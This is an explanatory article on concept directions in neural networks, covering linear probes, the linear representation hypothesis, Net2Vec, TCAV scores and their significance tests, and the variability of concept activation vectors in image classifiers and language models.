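# Concept directions in image classifiers and language models: from TCAV to steering vectors

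## What does it mean for a network to hold a concept as a direction?

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal activations that researchers take to represent something people recognise, such as stripes, the French language or honesty. In 2018 researchers developed a method that uses these vectors to test image classifiers. Others now use them on language models to identify what a model is computing and to change what it writes. Both uses treat a network's activations as points in a space with many dimensions, and assume that at least some human concepts correspond to directions in that space.

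### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a list of a thousand numbers specifies a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space. Lengths, angles and straight lines work there much as they do in two dimensions.

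An image classifier takes a photograph and gives a score to each class on a fixed list ("zebra", "fire engine"). In the usual design, the numbers in a layer form a grid laid over the picture, with one number for each of many channels at every position. Each channel responds to the same kind of pattern wherever it appears. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list the shapes for ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The picture enters as a 224 by 224 grid with three colour channels. An early layer has a 28 by 28 grid with 256 channels, and the last ones have a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048. The early layer's activation therefore has about 200,000 numbers. Researchers either put them all into one long vector or average each channel over the grid, which gives a much shorter vector but loses the information about where things were in the picture.

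A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps one vector per token. The vector starts out as a fixed list of numbers for that token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because each token has its own vector, getting a single activation for a whole sentence requires choosing one token or averaging over several.

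Two properties of the residual stream matter for concept directions. First, layers communicate by adding vectors to it, so a researcher who adds a vector is using the same operation the layers use. Second, its coordinate axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So there is little reason to expect coordinate 512 to mean anything by itself, and more reason to look for directions that combine coordinates.

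### Dot products, angles and boundaries

Suppose a layer represented each image with only two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a graph. A striped shirt is at (3, 4) and a plain one at (4, 0). The direction (3, 4) is a candidate for "striped". The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, which gives 3×3 + 4×4 = 25 for the striped shirt and 3×4 + 4×0 = 12 for the plain one. The larger the dot product, the further the point lies along the direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. The striped shirt has a cosine similarity of 1 with the "striped" direction, and the plain one 0.6.

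A linear classifier computes a dot product and compares it with a threshold. With weights (3, 4) and a threshold of 15, it separates the striped shirt from the plain one. The points that score exactly 15 form a straight line. The vector (3, 4), which is perpendicular to that line, is called its normal. In a thousand dimensions, the line becomes a flat boundary called a hyperplane, which still has a single normal. That normal is one of the most common choices for a concept direction. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to predict whether a property is present.

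Moving the plain shirt one unit along the normal, to (4.6, 0.8), raises its score from 12 to 17, so the classifier labels it striped. A step along the normal always raises the classifier's score, so this increase gives no information about the network. The only way to find out whether the network would treat the shifted point as a striped shirt is to run the network's remaining layers on that point.

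The cosine similarity between two concept directions can change even when the network's computation does not. Take two directions at right angles, (3, 4) and (4, −3), each a difference between activations. If we double the second unit's output and halve the weights with which the next layer reads it, the network computes the same thing, but the directions become (3, 8) and (4, −6), and their cosine similarity falls from 0 to about −0.58. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for the last layer of a language model, where training does not determine the right way to measure angles. They propose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are at right angles. But nearly right angles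 are weaker evidence than they look, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view, an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The activation for a photograph of a striped red shirt would be roughly "a lot of stripes" plus "a lot of red" plus "some shirt". The directions need not be exactly at right angles, so the space can hold far more features than it has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, finds that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons,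 even if a linear readout has to recover them.

The name "linear representation hypothesis" is recent, at least in this sense. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Toy Models of Superposition*. They count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, said in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had combined two separate ideas, that each feature has a single dimension and that features add up, and scale with their intensity, as vectors do. Olah thinks the second is the one that matters. The distinction is needed because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions.

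The scope of the hypothesis is also unsettled. The strong form is that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the weekday circle already counts against it. The weak form is that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak form, since a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some". They would prefer that each claim cover a single model, layer, feature and dataset.

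The best illustration is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its activations represent the board linearly, but they encode whose piece is on each square, while the researchers first looked for the piece's color. Linear probes for "my piece" against "your piece" were 99 percent accurate. Probes for black against white were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, which by itself would look like a failure of the hypothesis that networks hold concepts as directions.

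### Readable, used, steerable

The claim that a network "has a direction for honesty" can mean at least three things. The first is that the concept is readable, meaning that an activation's position along the direction shows whether the concept is present. The second is that later layers use the direction to compute the output. The third is that the concept is steerable, meaning that pushing the activation along the direction changes the output as a change in the concept itself would. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as if it settled the others.

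Readability is the easiest to show. An early layer of ResNet-50 produces 200,000 numbers per image, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any arbitrary group of a few hundred images from any others. A probe's score is therefore informative only on examples not used to fit it. Even then, a good score may not reflect anything the network has learned. When Alain and Bengio probed a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, the random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8 percent to 2 percent. A probe may also detect something correlated with the concept. Park and colleagues give the example that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

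To test whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers can remove that information and check whether the model performs worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

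A probe could identify part of speech (noun, verb and so on) in BERT with 92 percent accuracy, and erasing that information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 percent. Erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 for guessing, but erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94 percent. Word-prediction accuracy was this high because the input included the word to be predicted. When that word was hidden, accuracy was 58 percent before any erasure, and erasing the phrase information lowered it by less than one point.

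Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no detectable relation between a probe's accuracy and the damage done by erasing the property. Six properties is a small sample, and the method removes only what a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so that what the probe reads in the last layers is left over. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with treating an accurate probe as evidence of how the model reasons. This caution has become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of language models, repeats that a layer can carry information that no later computation uses.

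For steering, a direction must change the model's output in a specific way. A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, if only into nonsense, so a change alone proves little. Park and colleagues require that adding the vector change the target concept without changing other concepts that can vary independently of it. For example, a vector for English to French should change the language without also changing "king" to "queen". Even successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, since the added vector might work by activating some part of the computation in a way that ordinary inputs seldom do.

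### Where the idea stood in 2017

The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it in text. Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues popularised an example in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), where subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The difference between the vectors for a male word and its female counterpart seemed to be roughly the same across such pairs. A companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), did the same with capitals, subtracting "Germany" from "Berlin" and adding "France" to reach "Paris".

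The arithmetic was less tidy than the examples suggest. The search excluded the words in the question, and without that rule the nearest vector might well have been one of them. Accuracy also depended on the choice of analogies. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had an accuracy of 75 percent on one analogy test and under 30 percent on a larger one. The resulting vector was used only to look up the nearest word, and no network computed anything further from it.

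Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to image classifiers, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained the probes to predict the network's own classes. On ResNet-50, which has a thousand classes, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent at the last layer they measured. No layer can contain more information about the class than the pixels did, but the layers rearrange that information until a flat boundary can pick out the class. Probes work for any property with labelled examples, so they are easy to apply to human concepts, but they measure only how well a linear classifier can read the property from a layer.

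A third group started from individual channels, or units, and asked which human concept each one matched. This required many labelled concepts, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several image collections into one they called Broden. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), who reused it in *Net2Vec*, give its size as over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most of these concepts, people had marked the exact pixels that showed them. Bau and colleagues took the top 0.5 percent of positions where each unit was most active and compared them with the marked regions. They divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered together, and counted the unit as a detector for the concept if the result exceeded 0.04. That threshold is low, but they report that other thresholds gave the same ranking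 of networks. Human raters accepted 71 percent of the resulting labels in the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people.

They then rotated that layer at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. Most directions in the layer therefore match nothing in Broden, which mildly supports concept directions because it means a match is unlikely to arise by chance. The result doesn't show that only single units represent concepts. A random mixture is a poor substitute for one fitted to a concept, and 256 units could hardly give 1,197 concepts a unit each.

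Fong and Vedaldi later fitted such mixtures, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether a class's score changes after a small step along a fitted direction. Almost all earlier evidence concerned what one can read from a network, and little of it concerned how the network uses that information. A direction called "stripes" is a list of numbers named by the person who chose the example pictures, so we still need evidence that the name fits.

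## How do Net2Vec and TCAV find and test a concept in an image classifier?

Net2Vec and TCAV start from pictures that people have labelled with a concept. Researchers run the pictures through a network, fit a linear classifier to the resulting activations, and take the classifier's weights as the concept direction. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, credit both methods with introducing this approach at the same time. They write that Net2Vec can learn from labels marking the exact pixels that show a concept, whereas TCAV uses only labels for whether a whole picture shows it.

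### Net2Vec: one weight per filter

A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel of a layer. Bau and colleagues had scored filters one at a time, so a concept spread over ten filters could appear to be missing from the network. Net2Vec learns one weight for each filter in the layer from the Broden pictures.

Net2Vec's main task is segmentation, marking the pixels that show a concept. One example is finding sheep using the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This layer has 256 filters, each of which produces a 13 by 13 grid of responses. Net2Vec keeps only the strongest 0.5 percent of each filter's responses, multiplies each grid by its filter's weight, and adds the grids together. It predicts sheep where the sum is high. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted region closer to the region that people marked. Weights can be negative,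 so if one filter responds to both sheep and horses and another only to horses, subtracting the second filter's grid from the first's leaves mostly sheep.

Each filter has the same weight at every position, so the direction for "sheep" is 256 numbers long and doesn't depend on where the sheep is in the picture. For classification, where the label covers the whole picture, Net2Vec averages each filter's activations over the grid before weighting them, and predicts only whether the concept is present. Half the training pictures contain the concept, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

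Net2Vec scores segmentation with intersection over union, the measure used in Network Dissection, which divides the area shared by the predicted and marked regions by the total area they cover. Net2Vec sums each area over all the pictures before dividing. If the regions share 20,000 pixels across the collection and together cover 100,000, the score is 0.2, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

### Combinations against single filters

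On average, the weighted combinations beat the best single filter at both segmentation and classification. For some colours they scored up to four times as high, even though colour is about the simplest thing a filter could detect. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* that, for some concepts, the combinations improved the segmentation score by up to 0.4 and classification accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. They tested 682 concepts for segmentation and 1,189 for classification.

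A single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so a well-fitted combination should do at least as well as any single filter on the pictures used to fit it. It can do worse on new pictures, and it did for a sizeable minority of concepts. Many of these concepts were small, filling about 1 percent of the picture, which is less than two of the 169 positions in AlexNet's fifth layer. Others had few examples, usually under a hundred in the classification task, and 256 weights can easily overfit so few pictures.

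Fong and Vedaldi also limited the number of filters a combination could use. Average classification accuracy levelled off at around 40 to 50 filters in every layer they used. The number needed for segmentation varied a lot by concept. "Airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as filters were added, "bird" and "cow" peaked with a few filters and then declined slightly, and "tv monitor" got much worse after its peak. "Bottle" and "chair" did best with one filter, but did badly even then. Fong and Vedaldi attributed this to overfitting and to the pictures for those two concepts coming from more than one source.

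A single filter can also respond to several concepts. In AlexNet's fifth layer, 13 filters scored above 0.15 for more than one concept, both on the pictures used for fitting and on new ones. One of them scored about 0.2 for horses, sheep and cows, and seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal. Another responded to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths, paisley and textures labelled "swirly". Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such a filter may detect one thing that people have no ready label for, in this case a swirling circular pattern. As Bau and colleagues had warned, a filter can't score well for a concept that is missing from Broden.

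The best filter for a concept can therefore still be a poor detector of it. In AlexNet's first layer, a single filter was the best available for 25 concepts, including aquarium, swimming pool, sea, lake and TV monitor, presumably because it responds to blue. Its scores ranged from 0.25 down to zero. In the fifth layer, 26 other pictures activated the best filter for "train" more strongly than any picture of a train did. The pictures that scored highest on the learned combination of filters mostly showed trains or similar-looking things, such as buses.

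These results show that information about most concepts is spread over many filters. Net2Vec doesn't test how later layers use those filters, so AlexNet itself may not combine them in the proportions Net2Vec learned.

### The same concept, two different vectors

Each concept has a vector with the same number of weights, so we can compare concepts by comparing their vectors. Fong and Vedaldi scaled the vectors to equal length and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. Many of the groups made sense. For example, one contained dog, cat, horse, sheep, cow and elephant, along with ear, tail, muzzle and fur.

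The groups depended on the task used to fit the vectors, even for the same network and layer. "Mountain" was grouped with rock, cliff, ruins, trench and badlands when the vectors were fitted for segmentation, but with water, boat, sea, sand and land when they were fitted for classification. This is probably because a lake in the foreground helps to predict that a picture contains a mountain, but not which pixels show it. Fong and Vedaldi likewise conclude that the classification vectors are more sensitive to context. In a two-dimensional plot of those vectors, sheep, cows and horses were close together and away from cats and dogs, which people more often photograph indoors.

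This bears directly on TCAV, which learns from whole-picture labels. A direction fitted to pictures of mountains may include some lake.

### TCAV: from example pictures to a vector

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes affect a network's prediction that an image shows a zebra. The user collects a concept set of pictures of striped things and a contrast set of random pictures. The pictures needn't come from the network's training data, and the network doesn't have to be retrained. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine.

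The user then chooses a layer, runs both sets of pictures through the network up to that layer, and records the activations. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid of activations into one long vector instead of averaging over it. For a layer the size of AlexNet's fifth, the vector has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 numbers. Each number gets its own weight, compared with 256 weights in total for Net2Vec, so each position in the picture has its own set of weights.

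Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual accuracy of these classifiers as 80 to 95 percent.

Kim and colleagues tested the classifiers on pictures held back from training. Those for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. Like a linear probe's accuracy, this shows only that the concept can be read from the layer's activations.

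### From a vector to a score

To test whether the class depends on the direction, TCAV treats the rest of the network as a function. It takes in the activation at the chosen layer and returns the logit for "zebra", which is the class's raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient of this function has one entry for each number in the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which the logit rises as that number rises. The dot product of the gradient with the CAV is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit rises as the activation moves along the CAV. Kim and colleagues call it the conceptual sensitivity of the class for that picture:

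S(x) = gradient of the class logit at x · CAV

For example, in a layer with only two numbers, the "striped" direction might be (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the zebra logit by about 0.004. For another zebra picture, the gradient might be (0.7, −0.9), which gives S = −0.3, so the same step would lower the logit. The gradient differs between pictures because the remaining layers are not linear.

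The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures whose sensitivity S is above zero. Suppose five zebra pictures have sensitivities of +0.90, +0.40, +0.02, +0.01 and −0.30. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If the +0.90 fell to +0.001, the score would still be 0.8, but if the +0.01 became −0.01, it would fall to 0.6. Five pictures with a sensitivity of +0.01 each would score 1, higher than the original five. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say that one could use a measure that takes size into account. *α-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a replacement, lists two limitations of the score: it ignores magnitude, and it jumps suddenly when a sensitivity crosses zero.

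A TCAV score of 0.05 means that the concept's effect was negative for 95 percent of the pictures, but the effect may have been tiny for all of them. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) therefore overstates the effect when it describes a low score as a strong negative effect. It also describes a score near 1 as a shift towards the class and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect.

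The effect can also be tiny because the CAV has little to do with what the class depends on. Suppose the gradient were (1, −0.7) for every zebra picture. With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), S would always be 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04, and the TCAV score would be 1, the maximum. But the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient, which is the direction that raises the logit fastest, would be only 0.03. The score shows that a step along the CAV consistently raises the logit, whereas the claim that "stripes are important for zebras" is about how much they matter.

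### Repeated training and the significance test

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They reason that a meaningful concept should give similar scores across runs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance variation would explain. At a score of 0.5, a step along the CAV raises the logit as often as it lowers it. They halve the usual significance threshold because they count two hypotheses, and they report only the CAVs that pass.

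The test removed some misleading results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, "dotted" scored high for the zebra class, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the textures whose CAVs passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

With this many runs, however, an average score only slightly different from 0.5 can pass the test. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5, far beyond the usual threshold. The test would count the concept as significantly related to the class, although a step along the CAV raises the logit for barely more than half of the pictures. The runs also change only the random pictures and keep the same concept set, so the test can't show whether a different 30 pictures of stripes would have given a different answer.

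The procedure used in practice sometimes differs from the one in the 2018 paper. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues describe the test as comparing the concept's scores with the scores of random CAVs, and Nicolson and colleagues describe it the same way. The example in Kim and colleagues' released code sets the number of random runs to 2.

### Relative CAVs

When the contrast set is random pictures, the CAV for stripes may also capture whatever distinguishes textures from ordinary photographs. For similar reasons, the CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from orthogonal. Kim and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, but for finer distinctions they offer relative CAVs, which replace the random pictures with examples of related concepts. For stripes, these might be dotted and meshed textures. The vector then points from "dotted or meshed"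 towards "striped", and what the three textures have in common largely cancels out.

Many of the best-known TCAV results use relative CAVs, so they compare concepts with one another. With only two concepts, such as brown and black hair, each CAV is the other with its sign reversed, which also reverses the sign of every sensitivity. If brown scores 0.9 for some class, black must score 0.1, ignoring any sensitivities of exactly zero. A class that makes no real use of hair colour could still produce these scores if the small effects were consistent. With three or more concepts, the scores don't determine each other so exactly, but each still describes a concept relative to the others the user included.

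### Findings in two standard classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and to a later network, Inception V3. Some results matched common sense, such as red mattering for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to biases that the networks had learned without any labels for gender or race. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the apron class, and one racial group was highly relevant to ping-pong balls. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. Other researchers had already noticed that images generated to activate the dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the dumbbell.

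Nobody knows how much each concept really matters to these networks, so agreement with common sense is weak evidence that the method works. A person who expects stripes to matter for zebras will find a high score convincing whether or not the method works. The results for dumbbells, aprons and ping-pong balls are somewhat stronger evidence, because they agree with earlier findings or suspicions about what these networks learn from their training pictures.

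Kim and colleagues also compared scores across layers, and treated those near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. The race concept's effect on the ping-pong class, for example, grew towards the output. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) point out that close to the output, the rest of the network is nearly linear. If it were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same for every picture, so every sensitivity would have the same sign and the score could only be 0 or 1. They saw scores become more extreme towards the output with their own variant of the method, so at least part of such a trend may come from how the score is calculated.

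### Checking that the vector fits its name

A more basic check is whether a CAV labelled "stripes" is related to stripes. Kim and colleagues sorted new pictures by their cosine similarity to a CAV and examined the most and least similar ones. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. They also altered a random image to activate a CAV as strongly as possible. The resulting patterns for the knitted texture, corgi and Siberian husky CAVs resembled those concepts.

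These are a few pictures judged by eye, with no measure of how often the sorting goes wrong. Pinstripes are a sensible match for "CEO" only because the pictures of CEOs presumably showed people in suits, so the vector labelled "CEO" may largely represent business clothing. Kim and colleagues suggest using the sorting to uncover biases in the example pictures.

### The caption experiment

To test the scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each on a different version of a purpose-built dataset. The dataset had three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and each picture had a caption written on it. In one version, the caption always matched the class, so a network could learn to recognise cabs either by how they look or by reading "cab". In the other three, a random word replaced the correct caption with a set probability, such as 30 percent, which made the captions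 less useful for identifying the class.

They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network should still do well if it had relied on the image and fail if it had relied on the caption. The results showed roughly which of the two each network had relied on, without using TCAV. To compute the TCAV scores, they made an "image" CAV from each class's pictures and a "caption" CAV from pictures with every pixel outside the caption shuffled.

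For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy without captions and a high score for the image concept. For cucumbers, the networks trained on noisier captions were more accurate without captions, as one would expect if the noise made them rely more on the image, and their scores for the image concept were also higher.

This experiment is the best evidence in the 2018 paper, because the answer came from the networks' behaviour and not from a person's expectations. But the test is narrow, because a written word and the rest of a photograph are about as easy to tell apart as two concepts can be, while most users of TCAV are interested in concepts that overlap, such as gender and clothing. The evidence that the score matched accuracy was also a comparison of two curves. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out that the experiment included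 no quantitative measure for comparing TCAV with other methods.

Yang and Kim (the lead author of the TCAV paper) built a larger test. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 100,000 pictures in which every object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. A good method should therefore rate objects as much more important to the object network than to the scene network. Of the methods they compared, TCAV showed the largest difference.

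Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, in which dogs appeared in one to all ten of the scene classes. A dog is a better clue to the scene when fewer classes contain dogs. TCAV's results tracked the accuracy lost when the dogs were removed more closely than any other method's did. Its scores can therefore rank networks by how much they rely on a clearly defined object. Yang and Kim's two further tests compared explanations of different pictures within one network, so they didn't apply to TCAV, which describes whole classes.

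### The study with 50 people

Kim and colleagues also used the caption networks to examine saliency maps, then the usual way to explain an image classifier. A saliency map highlights the pixels of one picture that most affect the class's score. Fifty people recruited online each looked at maps for one network, either the one with fully reliable captions or the one whose captions were all noise. In each of six tasks they saw four pictures with their maps. They rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, and how confident they felt.

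People using saliency maps identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study used two kinds of saliency map, and whenever one kind led people to the right concept, the other didn't.

The study is evidence against relying on saliency maps for this sort of question, but it can't show that people understand TCAV scores any better, because the participants never saw one. A user could also confidently misread a score of 0.8 as meaning that stripes account for 80 percent of the decision.

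### A disagreement with a doctor

The last test used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The grades ran from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe). Doctors decide the level by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as the concepts, and an expert told them which signs belong to which level.

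At level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one they don't use. At level 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as they should, but so did HMA, a broader category of aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher level. The network also tended to grade level 1 cases as level 2, and HMA appears more often in level 2 pictures. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

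Kim and colleagues hoped the method would let an expert who knows nothing about gradients find a specific fault and say what to change, as happened here. The explanation is plausible because the high HMA score coincided with a known type of error. But they didn't make the network less sensitive to HMA and check whether it then made fewer mistakes at level 1. The only evidence linking the score to the error is one doctor's judgement and the fact that the two occurred together.

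### Small steps and real changes

TCAV measures how a tiny step along a concept's direction in activation space affects the prediction, without altering the picture. Adding real stripes to a picture may not move the activation in that direction. A finding that a network is "sensitive to stripes" therefore doesn't guarantee that adding stripes would change the prediction, though a user would naturally read it that way.

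Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change the role the concept plays in the prediction. He accepts TCAV as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. The accuracy of TCAV's concept classifier is relevant to the first condition. TCAV's sensitivities are relevant to the second, but they measure the effect of only an infinitesimal change to the activations.

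Pfau and colleagues tested how well TCAV's sensitivities match the changes in a network's predictions when the concept in an image is changed. They trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph tissue, after raising the contrast of the cancerous images so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. Then they changed the contrast of individual test images by 3 percent, recorded how much each prediction moved, and checked whether the sensitivities ranked pairs of images in the same order as the recorded changes. At an early layer, the sensitivities ranked 45 percent of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, and at three later layers they ranked about 70 percent correctly. Pfau and colleagues' own method, which takes a full step along the CAV and reruns the remaining layers, ranked 83 to 92 percent of pairs correctly at the same four layers.

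The CAVs therefore contained useful information about contrast, but much of it was lost by using the gradient instead of taking an actual step. Kim and colleagues designed the score to describe a whole class, where errors on single images might partly cancel out. But Pfau and colleagues also found that every layer they tried passed TCAV's significance test for pairings chosen to be implausible, such as textures and great white sharks.

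## Did concept directions in image classifiers give stable answers?

A TCAV score depends on choices that most users don't consider part of their question. Someone who asks whether stripes matter for zebras also has to pick a layer and a set of random pictures, and may not notice that the stripes in the example pictures are mostly on one side. If the score changes a lot with these choices, we learn little about the network from it. Researchers have tested how much it changes by keeping the concept, and usually its example pictures, the same while varying everything else.

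### New random pictures

Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times because the random pictures affect it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* works out how many random pictures and how many runs a user needs. It keeps the concept pictures fixed and increases the number of random pictures, N. It measures a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws of random pictures. For logistic regression, a common way to fit the linear classifier, this sum falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large.

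The reason is easiest to see with a simpler kind of CAV, the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average activation of the random ones. The concept pictures are the same in every run, so only the average over the random pictures changes. With N independently drawn random pictures, the variance of that average is the variance of a single picture's activation divided by N.

The experiments used between 10 and 300 random examples, with 50 CAVs trained at each sample size. They covered image classifiers, text models, models that combine pictures with text, and a network that predicts people's income from a table of personal data. In all of them, the CAV's variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

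In most of these settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as N grew, even though the CAV became more stable. This is probably because the score depends on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. A zebra picture might have a sensitivity of exactly zero if the contrast set were infinitely large. With any real contrast set, its estimated sensitivity is a small number that is about as likely to be positive as negative. Adding random pictures makes the number smaller, but its sign remains just as unpredictable. Adding zebra pictures may not help either. All the sensitivities in a run come from the same CAV, so those near zero can change sign together instead of cancelling out.

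Few pictures will have a sensitivity of exactly zero, and for the rest the sign does settle eventually, though this can take a very large contrast set. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.01 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the number of random pictures in the contrast set. The estimate then has the right sign 54 percent of the time with 100 random pictures and 84 percent of the time with 10,000. So the score may well settle with enough pictures, but not with the few hundred that people normally use.

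### A score without the jump at zero

The five zebra pictures from the previous section had sensitivities of +0.90, +0.40, +0.02, +0.01 and −0.30, which gave a TCAV score of 0.8. Suppose a new set of random pictures changes +0.02 to −0.02 and +0.01 to −0.01, so the score drops to 0.4. A user would conclude from the first run that stripes usually count towards "zebra", and from the second that they more often count against it, although no sensitivity changed by more than 0.04.

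*α-TCAV* replaces the count with a smooth function. Instead of 1 for a positive sensitivity and 0 for a negative one, each picture contributes Φ(αS). Here S is the sensitivity, α is a number that sets how steep the function is, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(2) is about 0.98 and Φ(−2) is about 0.02. With α = 1, the five pictures give:

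| First run: S | Counts as | Φ(S) | Second run: S | Counts as | Φ(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.90 | 1 | 0.816 | +0.90 | 1 | 0.816 |
| +0.40 | 1 | 0.655 | +0.40 | 1 | 0.655 |
| +0.02 | 1 | 0.508 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.492 |
| +0.01 | 1 | 0.504 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.496 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0.382 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.382 |
| **Average** | **0.8** | **0.573** | **Average** | **0.4** | **0.568** |

A very large α gives the ordinary score, while a very small α gives every picture 0.5, whatever its sensitivity. Scoring every picture 0.5 would be perfectly stable but useless, so stability can't be the only goal.

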